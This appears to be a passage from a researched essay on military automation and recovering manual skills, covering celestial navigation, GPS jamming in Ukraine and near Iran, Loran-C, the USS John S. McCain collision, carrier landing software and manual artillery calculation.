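The most demanding test on record took place in February 2022, when the amphibious assault ship USS *Essex* sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego without electronic navigation on the bridge. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025) is a first-hand account by Walter O'Donnell, who was the lead navigation instructor at Newport, and Caroline Stanton Chlaupek, who was the ship's navigator. They used neither GPS nor STELLA and worked out every fix by hand.

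The ship was five miles off track on the first day and stayed within two miles after that. By the time it reached San Diego, the crew were consistently plotting within one mile of the track. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, sailors in another compartment watched the GPS position throughout and had orders to step in if the ship strayed ten miles, which it never did.

The voyage took five days (six in the Navy's account). Both navigators were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, including three to four hours of calculations. They routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and cloud twice extended the gap beyond 15 hours. At 16 knots, a one-degree course error puts a ship more than three miles off track in 12 hours, and the crew would not discover it until morning.

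*Essex* had also prepared far more than most ships. Chlaupek had trained the bridge crew before deployment and had them keep practice plots across the Pacific in both directions, checking their work against GPS. One of the two experts was a visiting instructor. The voyage shows that a well-prepared Navy crew can cross an ocean this way, but not that an ordinary crew could do so without warning or that two people could keep up 18-hour days for a month. The destroyer USS *Porter* made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023, but its navigator had volunteered too.

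Routine practice looks much weaker. Since 2015, the Navy's rules have required every surface ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation every day. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on his navigators' course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted it was the first part of the job they gave up when administrative work piled up. Some may never have been responsible for the task because they were still training as navigators, but under a daily rule most should at least have taken part. The U.S. Naval Institute article makes a similar complaint about the Coast Guard, saying that most sextants there are checked in annual property inventories more often than watch officers use them.

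Training has expanded since then. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, from mid-2026, reports that the Newport course has grown from five weeks to seven, though it covers electronic systems as well as celestial navigation. Ships on open-ocean crossings must practise celestial navigation, and O'Donnell says graduates boast of sailing 3,000 miles without GPS. *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* (2026), a report from the military news service DVIDS, describes new quartermasters learning celestial navigation at Great Lakes, Illinois, in April 2026. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Quartermaster (QM)* (2026) lists ten celestial tasks as core work for junior petty officers, including fixing the ship's position from morning or evening stars. More senior sailors must be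 able to supervise a full day's navigation without GPS. The standard does not specify how accurate a fix must be.

Nobody appears to have published a test of randomly chosen ships. The successes come from crews that volunteered, and the people who reported those successes took part or work for the Navy. O'Donnell supplied much of the evidence, both good and bad. His admission about his own students deserves particular weight because he champions the subject and has little reason to exaggerate how few people practise it.

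### Two readings of the case

The case supports the view that a lost skill can be rebuilt. The Navy cut celestial navigation, a difficult skill, from its schools and was teaching it to ship navigators again five years later. The reversal required an order, borrowed teaching materials and a few dozen hours of class time, and no navy-wide crisis forced it. A few years after that, crews were crossing oceans with sextants. The strong version of the lock-in argument, which holds that a force that stops practising a skill soon cannot recover it, is wrong about celestial navigation.

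The Navy restored celestial navigation only as a backup. An Academy official told Ocean Navigator in 2013 that encrypted GPS was the primary source of fixes in the open ocean, and the later changes did not alter that. The Navy had no reason to go back to celestial navigation as its primary method, because the stars give a less accurate position, less often, for more work. The case therefore cannot show whether such a rollback is possible. Even as a backup, the skill depends on daily practice that many crews skip.

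Celestial navigation was also unusually easy to bring back. Old textbooks still work because the stars have not changed. Civilian schools kept teaching the skill, and yachtsmen kept buying sextants. When the Academy cut its course in 1998, the *New York Times* ran an editorial lamenting the loss. *Essex*'s crew could use GPS to check every practice fix. A ship in mid-ocean can also usually wait until dawn to determine its position.

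An air-defence crew that wanted to label radar tracks by hand again would have few of these advantages. No civilian licence requires the skill, the aircraft and tactics the crew must recognise keep changing, and the crew may have seconds to decide. Trainees could check their labels against recorded tracks, if someone had kept them. The force would also need its own equivalent of Kings Point, a small school that keeps teaching the manual method every year even when no unit uses it.

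## What forces did when GPS was jammed

Jamming tests dependence on GPS more severely than most exercises do, because the enemy chooses when it happens and the people affected must manage with the skills and equipment they already have. When sailors practise with a sextant, they choose the day, and someone on board can usually check their work against GPS. Armies in Ukraine have fought under heavy jamming for years, and merchant ships near Iran have sailed through it since at least 2025.

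### How GPS works and how an enemy blocks it

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver compares that time with its own clock. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver's cheap clock is always slightly wrong, however, which adds the same error to every measured distance, *r*:

*r* = √((*x* − *X*)² + (*y* − *Y*)² + (*z* − *Z*)²) + *c* × *b*

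Here (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) is the satellite's position, (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, *c* is the speed of light, and *b* is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver has to find four unknowns (*x*, *y*, *z* and *b*), so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Finding *b* also lets the receiver correct its clock, so it supplies precise time as well as position.

The GPS signal that reaches the ground carries only about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Jamming drowns it in noise on the same frequency. With a clear line of sight, a one-watt jammer ten kilometres away delivers more than 10,000 times as much power as the satellite. Spoofing uses imitation signals to make the receiver calculate a false position or time. Ukraine's Lima system both jams and spoofs Russian bombs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* (2025). Jamming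 usually makes the position vanish from a navigator's screen. Under spoofing, the screen still shows a position, and the navigator may trust it until something else looks wrong.

Armed forces use GPS to navigate, guide weapons, synchronise radios and track friendly units. People can take over most of this work, though less well. Soldiers can navigate by map and compass. Frequency-hopping radios need matching clocks, which operators can set by hand. Units can report their positions by voice for a clerk to plot. But nobody can steer an artillery shell in flight by hand, so an army whose shells lose their guidance has to repair it, replace it or do without it.

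### Guided weapons in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates. It combines GPS with an inertial unit, whose sensors track the shell's movement. A jammer can't affect the inertial unit, but small errors in its measurements build up during flight. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur*, a report from the Pentagon's test office, American self-propelled guns in Iraq had fired 87 of the shells by October 2010, with a reported accuracy better than 10 metres. No opponent there could jam GPS as Russia can.

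The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments, written between autumn 2023 and April 2024, of how GPS-guided weapons performed against Russia. According to these assessments, more than 50% of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but under 10% did several months later. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told Congress that the rate fell further and faster, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, and credited the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence think tank.

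If each shell hits with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* shells hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of a hit, a gun crew needs five shells when *p* is 50% and 29 when it is 10%. With Patt's figures, the number rises from three to 49. The calculation assumes that each shell hits or misses independently, which understates the number of Excalibur shells needed under jamming, because a jammer near the target affects every shell fired at it.

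The exact hit rates are uncertain because, as the Ukrainian analysts cautioned, gunners fired far fewer shells late in the period and observers did not see many of them land. Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and The Post's reporters could not establish why. But the two accounts agree that the shell, which had a reputation for hitting at the first attempt, came to miss most of the time.

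Ukrainian gunners largely stopped using Excalibur and fired standard shells instead. This is the clearest case in the war of a force returning to an older method, and it required no retraining because crews had been firing standard shells all along. They found these easier to use than Excalibur, which needed extra calculations and programming before each shot. They gave up only the guidance inside the shell, and still commonly used tablet software to work out their aim.

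With most other weapons, Ukraine and its suppliers tried to repair or protect the guidance. The table uses the Ukrainian assessments and The Post's interviews, except for the 2025 upgrade, which comes from Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025).

| Weapon | Performance under jamming | Response |
|---|---|---|
| JDAM (a guidance kit for ordinary bombs) | Misses of 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres within weeks of its arrival in February 2023 | Improved guidance in May 2023; hit rates fell again in July but exceeded 60% for much of the year |
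| Rockets from HIMARS launchers | Misses of 15 metres or more | Drone attacks on known jammers before firing, and extra positioning equipment for the launchers |
| Small Diameter Bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit | None needed by spring 2024 |
| Ground-launched version of the same bomb | Ineffective | Upgrade against jamming, with deliveries due to resume in 2025 |

The JDAM figures show that a repair can be short-lived. Russian forces added more jammers over the summer, and Ukrainian officials told The Post that they expected the weapons then working well to become much less effective within a year. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that leaked American documents suggested jamming was causing some of the bombs to miss.

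One Ukrainian official said HIMARS rockets were "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, while another said Kyiv still considered them effective. Both may be right for different targets, since a rocket that misses by 15 metres can still damage a fuel depot but lands in the water beside a pontoon bridge. In January 2024 Ukraine's command asked its allies for M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and have no guidance to jam. Like the return to standard shells, this was a request for less automation, but the rockets make up for lost accuracy by spreading their explosives more widely, not by relying on human skill.

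The British Storm Shadow cruise missile resisted jamming better because it has two ways of finding its position besides GPS, one of which matches the ground below to a stored map. When one automatic system failed, another took over without human action.

People still had much to do, but they needed a new skill. Patt said that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers achieved about 50% efficiency, while units that relied on companies to change their software struggled to reach 20%. He didn't define efficiency, and programmers may have been drawn to units that were already better. If the difference is real, the people who helped most under jamming were those who could quickly change the drones' software, a skill they would not have learned by practicing without the drones.

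### Russia's glide bombs

Russia faced the same problem. Its UMPK kits add wings and satellite guidance to old Soviet bombs, so aircraft can release them far from Ukrainian air defences. In February 2025 the Russian military blogger Fighterbomber wrote of the jammed bombs, "They do not hit", according to EurAsian Times. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise* reports that Russian forces by then needed up to 16 bombs to hit one target reliably. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet and has a reason to stress Russian failure, but Fighterbomber is pro-Russian and had no such reason to say the bombs were missing.

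Russia changed the kit on its bombs rather than have pilots go back to aiming unguided bombs by eye and bombsight. Pilots doing that would have had to fly close to the target, within range of Ukrainian missiles, and practice would not have removed that danger. In April 2025 Fighterbomber reported a version of the kit with an improved satellite receiver. Better-protected receivers typically combine several aerials, which lets them cancel signals from the direction of a jammer. Russia also extended the bombs' range, which Euromaidan Press describes as a way to fly beyond Ukraine's jammers.

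Russia also dropped many more glide bombs. *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, estimates about 3,500 a month in early 2025. *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* (Aris, 2026) puts the monthly total at 8,385 by July 2026. It cites the analyst Clement Molin, who estimates that around half land in open country and only about 5% hit a real military position. Molin has mapped fewer than half of the reported strikes and could not know each bomb's intended target, so jamming may account for only part of this inaccuracy. Even at 5%, 8,385 bombs a month would produce about 420 hits. Russia could sustain so many misses because it had thousands of old bombs to convert.

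In Ukraine, forces mostly responded to jamming by switching to better or different machines and making heavier use of the weapons that still worked. They went back to a simpler method when they already used it every day, as with standard shells, or when the weapon could cover a wide area without hitting a precise point. This does not show that lost skill blocked a return to manual work, because no soldier had ever done by hand what the failed guidance did. The war is therefore poor evidence about tasks that people once did well.

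### Ships and strikes around Iran

Navigation at sea is such a task, and GPS jamming around Iran has tested it twice. During the war of June 2025, jamming affected an average of 972 ships a day between 15 and 18 June, according to Windward, a maritime data company. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region lost GPS at least once on the worst day. Jamming spread further after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* counts more than 1,650 affected vessels on 7 March.

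Many of the false positions reached other ships. Merchant vessels carry AIS, a radio system that broadcasts each ship's identity and its position from GPS. In the first days of the 2026 war, AIS showed ships at airports and at a nuclear power plant, according to Windward. Researchers at the University of Texas thought an experienced crew might be able to cross the strait alone by sight, but the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) warns that the problem multiplies when every ship broadcasts its errors to the others. A well-trained officer can ignore the chart display and use radar and binoculars, but cannot correct the false positions that other ships transmit.

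Traffic through the strait collapsed in March 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) gives missiles and drones as the main reason, so the collapse doesn't show that ships can't manage without GPS. After the ceasefire in June 2025, traffic had returned to near-normal levels while intense jamming continued. Crews evidently got through, but nobody seems to have recorded how many navigated by radar and eye and how many waited for the signal to return.

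Even less is public about military forces. American forces hit hundreds of targets a day during the 2026 campaign, so jamming did not stop them, but no published hit rates show how much accuracy they lost. In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee wrote of an "exponential increase in jamming experienced by the joint force" and complained that receivers in the field lag behind the satellites because the services give them low priority. The committee's text appears in RNTF's *House Armed Services Committee Calls for Single PNT Overseer* (2026).

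The Pentagon favours adding more machines. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reports in *Defense Navigation Capabilities* (2021) that the department intends to keep GPS at the core of its navigation and add other technologies for when it fails. The programmes named in GAO's *GPS Alternatives* include a protected receiver for soldiers on foot and an Automated Celestial Navigation System. The Navy may end up with both a machine that does the sextant's job and officers it has retrained to use a sextant.

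### Map, compass and memory

A soldier who loses GPS on land can in theory navigate with a map, but years of GPS use may weaken that ability in two ways. People may not learn a particular place while a device guides them through it, and they may become worse at finding their way in general. Experiments have only partly separated these two effects.

There is reasonable evidence that people who follow GPS learn less about where they are. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk through an unfamiliar part of a Japanese city. Those with a GPS device walked farther and stopped more often than those with a paper map. They also pointed less accurately towards places on the route than people who had first walked it with a guide. A patrol that loses its signal halfway may therefore know less about where it is than one that used a map from the start, even if both read maps equally well.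 Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar problem when they took over a process they had not been following.

There is less evidence for a general decline. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot of McGill University reported on 50 regular drivers who navigated virtual environments without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and the heavier GPS users had declined more steeply. Heavy users had not reported a worse sense of direction, which counts against the idea that poor navigators simply choose GPS. But 13 people are too few to settle the question, and nobody in the study used a compass or read contour lines.

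Military data would help most, but no armed force seems to have published its map-and-compass test pass rates for the years when GPS spread. When the US Army lengthened basic infantry training from 14 weeks to 22 in 2018, it gave some of the extra time to land navigation, as one would expect of an army worried about the skill. Like the Navy's return to celestial navigation, this restores a backup, since soldiers still carry GPS receivers. An army could find out whether the extra training works by testing the same soldiers on a compass course at the end of training and again after two years in a unit.

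### Loran-C and the missing backup

GPS replaced other machines as well as maps and sextants. One was Loran-C, a network of radio stations. A receiver measured the difference between the arrival times of pulses from two stations, which placed the user somewhere on a curve. A second pair of stations gave another curve, and the user was where the two crossed. Because the stations were on the ground and transmitted strong, low-frequency signals, an enemy would have found their signals much harder to jam than those from satellites. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft and tanks relied heavily on Loran-C because GPS receivers were scarce, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users*.

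Faga (2015) told Congress that eLoran, an upgraded version of Loran, gives a position to within about 10 metres and the time to within 50 billionths of a second. It covers only a region and gives no altitude on its own. The Department of Homeland Security announced in 2008 that it would build eLoran as a backup to GPS. Security Magazine's *It's Soon All Over for Loran-C* (2010) reports that the next president called the old system obsolete, and that by January 2010 the department had certified that GPS did not need Loran-C as a backup. The Coast Guard switched off the American signal on 8 February 2010. The Coast Guard's *Coast Guard terminates LORAN-C signal* (2010) calls Loran "antiquated" and says that the armed forces no longer required it.

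In December 2014 Congress stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling the stations, and in 2018 it passed a law requiring a land-based backup for GPS timing if Congress also provided the money, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, the government's legislative history. By 2024 most of the roughly 25 remaining sites were derelict and had no antennas, and RNTF (2024) thought that starting afresh might cost less than reusing them. The Transportation Department had asked whether any company wanted to run a commercial eLoran service without federal money. No company said it needed the old stations, so the department declined to take them over.

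The Navy put celestial navigation back into its navigators' course after five years. More than sixteen years after the Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, the United States "currently lacks a backup or alternative to GPS", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026* (2026). A radio network is harder to bring back than a course because it needs land, antennas and receivers at the same time. Investors hesitate to build a network when nobody can receive its signal, and shipowners won't buy receivers until the signal exists. RNTF, which campaigns for a ground-based system, regards the lack of a major customer as the most important obstacle.

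Political reluctance explains much of the delay, however. RNTF reports that presidents have regularly asked Congress to repeal the timing law in their budget requests since 2018. Britain has been willing to pay, and it had a head start because it never switched off its eLoran timing signal, but the work will still take years. It has committed to four more transmitters, and Inside GNSS reports that Britain expects full navigation service in England, Wales and the Channel by 2030, and in Scotland and the North Sea from 2032. China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their own Loran systems running, and some maritime experts are now considering whether ships in the Strait of Hormuz could use the Saudi one.

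American agencies are still testing replacements. The Transportation Department paid nine companies just over $7 million to try out their technologies, and in March 2026 its researchers delivered a report on the first tests, according to the Volpe Center's *Executing Rapid Phase of the U.S. DOT Complementary Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2026). The Pentagon may move sooner. In September it announced Fortress America, a programme to keep domestic bases working through attacks and power cuts, and a senior official said in October that it would include "ground-based GPS". RNTF's *US DOD's Fortress America Program* (2026) lists what the Pentagon had not decided or disclosed, including whether civilians could use the signal and whether the project would go ahead. By the start of December the Pentagon had published no further details, RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) reports. The same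 official also promised underground inertial reference networks and laser communication links, which, like ground-based GPS, would not require anyone on the base to read a map.

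## Ship handling, carrier landings and artillery without automation

Steering destroyers, landing jets on carriers and aiming howitzers are all jobs that people have done without a computer's help, unlike the guidance that jamming disrupted in Ukraine. For each job, the US armed forces have had to decide whether the old practice was still worth funding. The Navy brought back an older control on its destroyers, but each revision of its carrier landing training leaves less unaided practice.

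### Teaching ship handling by computer

In 2003 the Navy replaced its classroom course for new surface warfare officers, the officers who run its ships, with computer-based study. This automated the teaching but not the ship handling, since sailors still steered and officers still gave them orders. Any harm to the Navy's skills would have come from new officers learning less, rather than from experienced officers losing skills they already had.

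Some classroom teaching had returned by 2017. After that year's collisions, a critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute said that a two-month introductory course prepared junior officers poorly to take charge of a watch. The critic thought new bridge procedures would achieve little if the people carrying them out had never learned the basics.

Another U.S. Naval Institute article, submitted before the collisions, warned that officers were staring at screens and losing their grasp of seamanship. It cites the cruiser USS *Port Royal*, which ran aground in 2009. Equipment had failed and the crew were tired and inexperienced, but Navy investigators concluded that they still had enough working sensors and visual cues to avoid the grounding. The article also describes how some electronic charts can mislead a poorly taught officer. When these charts lose GPS, they keep moving the ship's symbol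 at its last known course and speed, so the display looks normal while the ship drifts away from the position shown.

### The collision of USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker, the *Alnic MC*, in the crowded Singapore Strait. Its crew began moving control of the engines from one touchscreen console to another and, without realising it, moved control of the steering too. The sailor at the helm believed the steering had failed.

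As the crew tried to regain control, the ship turned left into the tanker's path. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* attributes the turn to a combination of causes. The crew could not hold their course because they thought they had lost steering. The left and right throttles did not match, so the propellers pushed unevenly. Sailors in the steering compartment at the stern also briefly applied left rudder. The ships collided within three minutes of the turn, according to Singapore's Ministry of Transport.

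Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage to the destroyer at over $100 million, while Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* estimates it at over $223 million.

The NTSB blamed the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. PassageMaker reproduces its findings that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The crew's training had not ensured that they could do this either. The U.S. Navy concluded that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the second in command, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure.

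The crew had never been properly taught to use the steering system, so their problem was not manual skill that had faded while a machine did the work. The steering was also in a setting called "backup manual mode", which let one station take control from another without the consent of the crew there. The investigators wanted the computer to help more with steering, and one of the NTSB's seven recommendations was that destroyers with this system should normally steer in a computer-assisted mode.

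According to the NTSB report quoted by Task & Purpose, physical throttles give the operator "immediate and tactile feedback" and make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. A sailor with a hand on two levers can feel that one is further forward, but on a touchscreen has to read two numbers while everyone on the bridge is trying to work out why the ship is turning.

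*U.S. Navy destroyers without physical throttles?*, an article on the marine electronics site Panbo, argues that touchscreen throttles were not a major factor in the collision. The NTSB did put oversight and training first, and the worst confusion concerned steering. But the NTSB also found that the mismatched throttles helped put the destroyer in front of the tanker, and its criticism of the touchscreen covered thrust as well as steering. Better training might have prevented the collision with the same screens in place, but that does not make the screens a good design.

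### Putting the levers back

After the collision, the organisation that maintains the Navy's surface ships surveyed the fleet about the console. The most common request was for physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding, called the answers "really eye-opening" in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The Navy announced the refit in August 2019, two years after the collision.

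Galinis also said that the levers had disappeared because no Navy specification covered bridge design, which gave shipbuilders a good deal of freedom, and they wanted to use new technology. The levers could be removed without anyone deciding that sailors didn't need them. Unlike the users in the lock-in argument, these sailors could still use the levers and had to ask for them back.

The Navy planned to fit the first throttles to USS *Ramage* in summer 2020, about a year after the announcement, and to start the wider programme within 18 to 24 months. The refit was to cover every *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyer with the touchscreen console, as well as new ships from DDG-128 onwards. The announcement did not give the number of ships or the cost. Galinis described the equipment as "almost" a kit, which Navy engineers could probably install without waiting for a major maintenance period.

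The Navy's refit was a modest reversal that replaced the touchscreen sailors had used to set the ship's speed with a lever they could feel. A person chose the speed in both cases, and the lever still worked through the ship's software, which the Navy had to modify and test. Because the refit did not give sailors back a task that a machine had been doing, it is weaker evidence that automation can be rolled back than the headlines about abandoning touchscreens suggested.

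The Navy also restored some teaching by revising the introductory course for new officers and adding one for the junior officer of the deck, who helps run the bridge watch. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Need for Basic Ship-Handling Instruction* (2021) credits the changes with giving officers more knowledge before they reach their first ship, but argues that the Navy was still neglecting the basics and calls for wider use of a separate ship-handling course. Officers use ship handling every day at sea, unlike celestial navigation, so better teaching improved their normal work and the Navy did not have to justify it as insurance.

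### How Precision Landing Mode works

A pilot landing on a carrier descends along a slope of about three degrees and tries to catch one of several steel wires with a hook under the tail. Without the new software, the pilot holds the aircraft at a fixed angle to the oncoming air, so that the hook hangs at the right height, and controls the descent with engine power, cutting it to sink faster and adding it to sink more slowly. The engines take time to respond when the pilot adds power, which is alarming if the aircraft is sinking too fast close to the ship.

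On a 3° glide slope, an aircraft that is one foot too high will land about 19 feet too far along a level deck. To stay on the slope, a pilot makes 200 to 300 small corrections in the last 18 seconds, or 11 to 17 per second, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

In Precision Landing Mode, originally called MAGIC CARPET, the computer moves the flaps to change the wing's lift when the pilot moves the stick to correct the glide path. The nose stays steady and the engine power changes less, so the pilot no longer has to keep correcting the side effects of the last correction. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode* reports that experienced users often need fewer than ten minor adjustments.

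With Precision Landing Mode, the pilot still flies the approach. The Navy also has a system that can land an aircraft with no help from the pilot. That system first landed a jet on a carrier in 1957, but it could not bring aircraft aboard quickly enough for routine use. Precision Landing Mode has changed training far more, even though it automates less of the task.

The Navy first deployed the software in 2017. Captain James McCall, whose air wing used it aboard USS *George H. W. Bush*, said it had cut the spread of touchdown points by about half. Seck (2017), in *New Carrier Landing Tech Wows Pilots on First Deployment*, reports that so many aircraft caught the same arresting cable that the squadrons had to rotate the cables. In two days of watching landings, she still saw at least one aircraft miss every cable and several abandon their approach.

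The U.S. Naval Institute article reports that, with the software, one aircraft in 598 passes missed the wires, and the share of approaches that ended in a successful landing rose from 92% to 98%. The article attributes the figures to a retired Navy test pilot who helped develop the software, so they are not independent measurements, but the worn cables are consistent with them.

### From manual backup to no backup

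McCall's one reservation in 2017 was that the software was not yet fully redundant, meaning that some faults could disable it. He still expected the youngest pilots to learn to land manually so that they had "a baseline to fall back on", but he expected that requirement to change once the software was fully redundant.

An upgrade in autumn 2020 let pilots keep using the mode after failures such as the loss of an engine. Stratchko (2021) reported for the Navy that in February 2021 new pilots qualified on a carrier with the mode for the first time, aboard USS *Gerald R. Ford*. By December, according to NAVAIR's *Navy's latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021), new Super Hornet and Growler pilots were training with it "from day one", and it had reduced air wings' training requirements by up to 50%. NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, did not explain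 how it calculated that figure. The Navy treated better reliability as a reason to train less, the opposite of what Bainbridge advised.

Flight school remained an exception because the T-45 training jet does not have the mode. Every student bound for fighters still had to make unaided landings on a carrier before graduating, until the Navy dropped the requirement in March 2025. TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots* quotes a Navy official who attributed the change to better technology in the fleet and the need to produce pilots faster. New fighter pilots now make their first carrier landings after graduation, in front-line jets equipped with the software.

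Cost is also a factor. Lieutenant Commander Trevor Phillips-Levine, a naval aviator interviewed in Sandboxx's *The Navy's plan for its next trainer jet*, said that providing a carrier for qualification costs more than $1 million a day and that carriers have packed schedules. White (2025), in *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn 'Wings of Gold'*, adds that students were spending weeks on expensive and possibly dangerous practice at a skill they would perform very differently for the rest of their careers. Sterling Gilliam, a retired captain who runs the naval aviation museum, told White that the change made sense and should make little difference to how good pilots eventually became.

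The Navy also tried the idea before adopting it. Phillips-Levine said that between 2022 and 2024, some groups of students skipped the early qualification and first landed on a carrier later. He said they landed as well as the others but did worse at "the admin around the boat", which he thought better briefings could fix. He gave no numbers. These students also flew aircraft with the software, so the trial did not test whether they could land without it.

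That result gives the critics some support. An experienced fighter pilot told TWZ in 2020 that carrier qualification was "more than catching the wire" and that students needed exposure to the radio calls, the traffic pattern and the stress. The students who skipped it did worse in similar areas. Executives at Sierra Nevada Corporation (SNC) made a different argument, that a pilot in trouble on a stormy night depends on muscle memory. SNC was offering the Navy a trainer designed to build it.

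How much the loss matters depends on whether pilots will ever need to land unaided. The U.S. Naval Institute article accepts that the Navy may eventually lose the skill, but argues that any electrical damage bad enough to disable the software would also make a manual landing impossible. If that is true, the skill is nearly useless as a backup, like landline telegraphy. A pilot can also land without the software by forgetting to turn it on. In 2022 an F-35C descended with too little power and hit the deck hard, and Phillips-Levine said that the pilot had failed to engage the landing mode. Investigators attributed the accident to pilot error. More manual practice might have saved the aircraft, but so might a warning that the mode was off, which would be much cheaper.

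Some pilots still learn the old method. In June 2026, 26 students qualified in T-45s aboard USS *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that 17 were going to the E-2 Hawkeye, a propeller-driven radar aircraft, and seven were from foreign forces. Only two were future American fighter pilots, who joined because there was room. The E-2 has no equivalent of Precision Landing Mode, so its pilots still routinely land unaided, although no one planned this as a way to keep the skill in reserve. The Navy is now developing a landing aid for the E-2 as well.

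### A trainer that never touches down

The next training jet will make the change harder to undo. The Navy has reduced what it must be able to do in stages.

| Stage | Landing practice that the new trainer must support |
|---|---|
| 2020 plan | About 1,200 carrier-style landings ashore and up to 45 touch-and-goes on a carrier per aircraft each year |
| Later draft | Six to ten carrier-style landings per training flight, ashore |
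| March 2025 request for information | Approaches ashore that end before the wheels touch |
| March 2026 final request | The same, with simulators preparing students for the landing itself |

The 2020 numbers come from TWZ's *The Navy's Next Jet Trainer*, and the later draft comes from Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Is Steaming Ahead On A New Trainer*. With the 216 aircraft the Navy now wants, the 2020 plan would have meant about 260,000 practice landings ashore a year, but the current plan includes no such landings in the new jet.

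The requirement matters because carrier pilots fly straight into the deck, without raising the nose just before touchdown to soften the impact as other pilots do. The aircraft therefore needs much stronger landing gear and a stronger frame, which make it more expensive to buy, and repeated hard landings make it more expensive to maintain. A navy cannot start practising carrier landings in an air force trainer without that strength just by changing the syllabus.

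Captain Duane Whitmer, who runs the programme, told Trevithick that the new system, counting aircraft and simulators together, "must be capable of training student pilots to land on a carrier". TWZ's *Navy's T-45 Replacement* notes that simulators still cannot fully recreate live flying, and that SNC's Freedom was the only proposed aircraft explicitly designed for carrier-style touchdowns. *SNC Withdraws From UJTS Competition, Leaving Textron As Sole Bidder* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that SNC pulled out in November, following Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The remaining bid, from Textron and Leonardo, uses the M-346N, a version of an existing land-based jet. SNC objected to the structure of the contract and said it would return if the Navy reconsidered, so its withdrawal does not show that the Navy rejected carrier practice a second time.

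Bringing back the old qualification would still be fairly simple. The T-45s can land on carriers, the Navy expects to fly them until 2040, and June's two fighter students show that the only other requirements are instructors and deck time. The new trainer is years away. Breaking Defense's *Navy unveils final RFP for new trainer aircraft to replace T-45 Goshawk* reports a contract award planned for March 2027 and a first production batch of seven aircraft in 2032, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Again Pushes Back New Trainer Deadline, Award Date* reports a further delay.

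After the last T-45 retires, the Navy would have to buy a different trainer or use front-line fighters if it wanted to teach unaided landings. Using fighters looks feasible, since pilots have to engage the landing mode and could presumably leave it off. But every practice landing would use up some of the service life of an aircraft the fleet needs for combat. Replacing the T-45 with the new trainer therefore makes a return to unaided landings more expensive, but still possible.

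### Aiming artillery with paper and tables

Artillery crews usually fire at targets that they cannot see. An observer reports where the target is, and a fire direction centre works out where to point the guns. By hand, its staff plot both positions on a chart and measure the distance and direction between them. If the target is 6,000 metres east and 8,000 metres north of the guns, the range is

√(6,000² + 8,000²) = 10,000 metres

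and the direction is the angle whose tangent is 6,000 ÷ 8,000, or about 37 degrees east of north. Gunners divide a circle into 6,400 mils instead of 360 degrees, because one mil is almost exactly one metre of sideways movement at a distance of 1,000 metres. That direction is about 655 mils. An error of three mils would move the shell about 30 metres to one side at this range.

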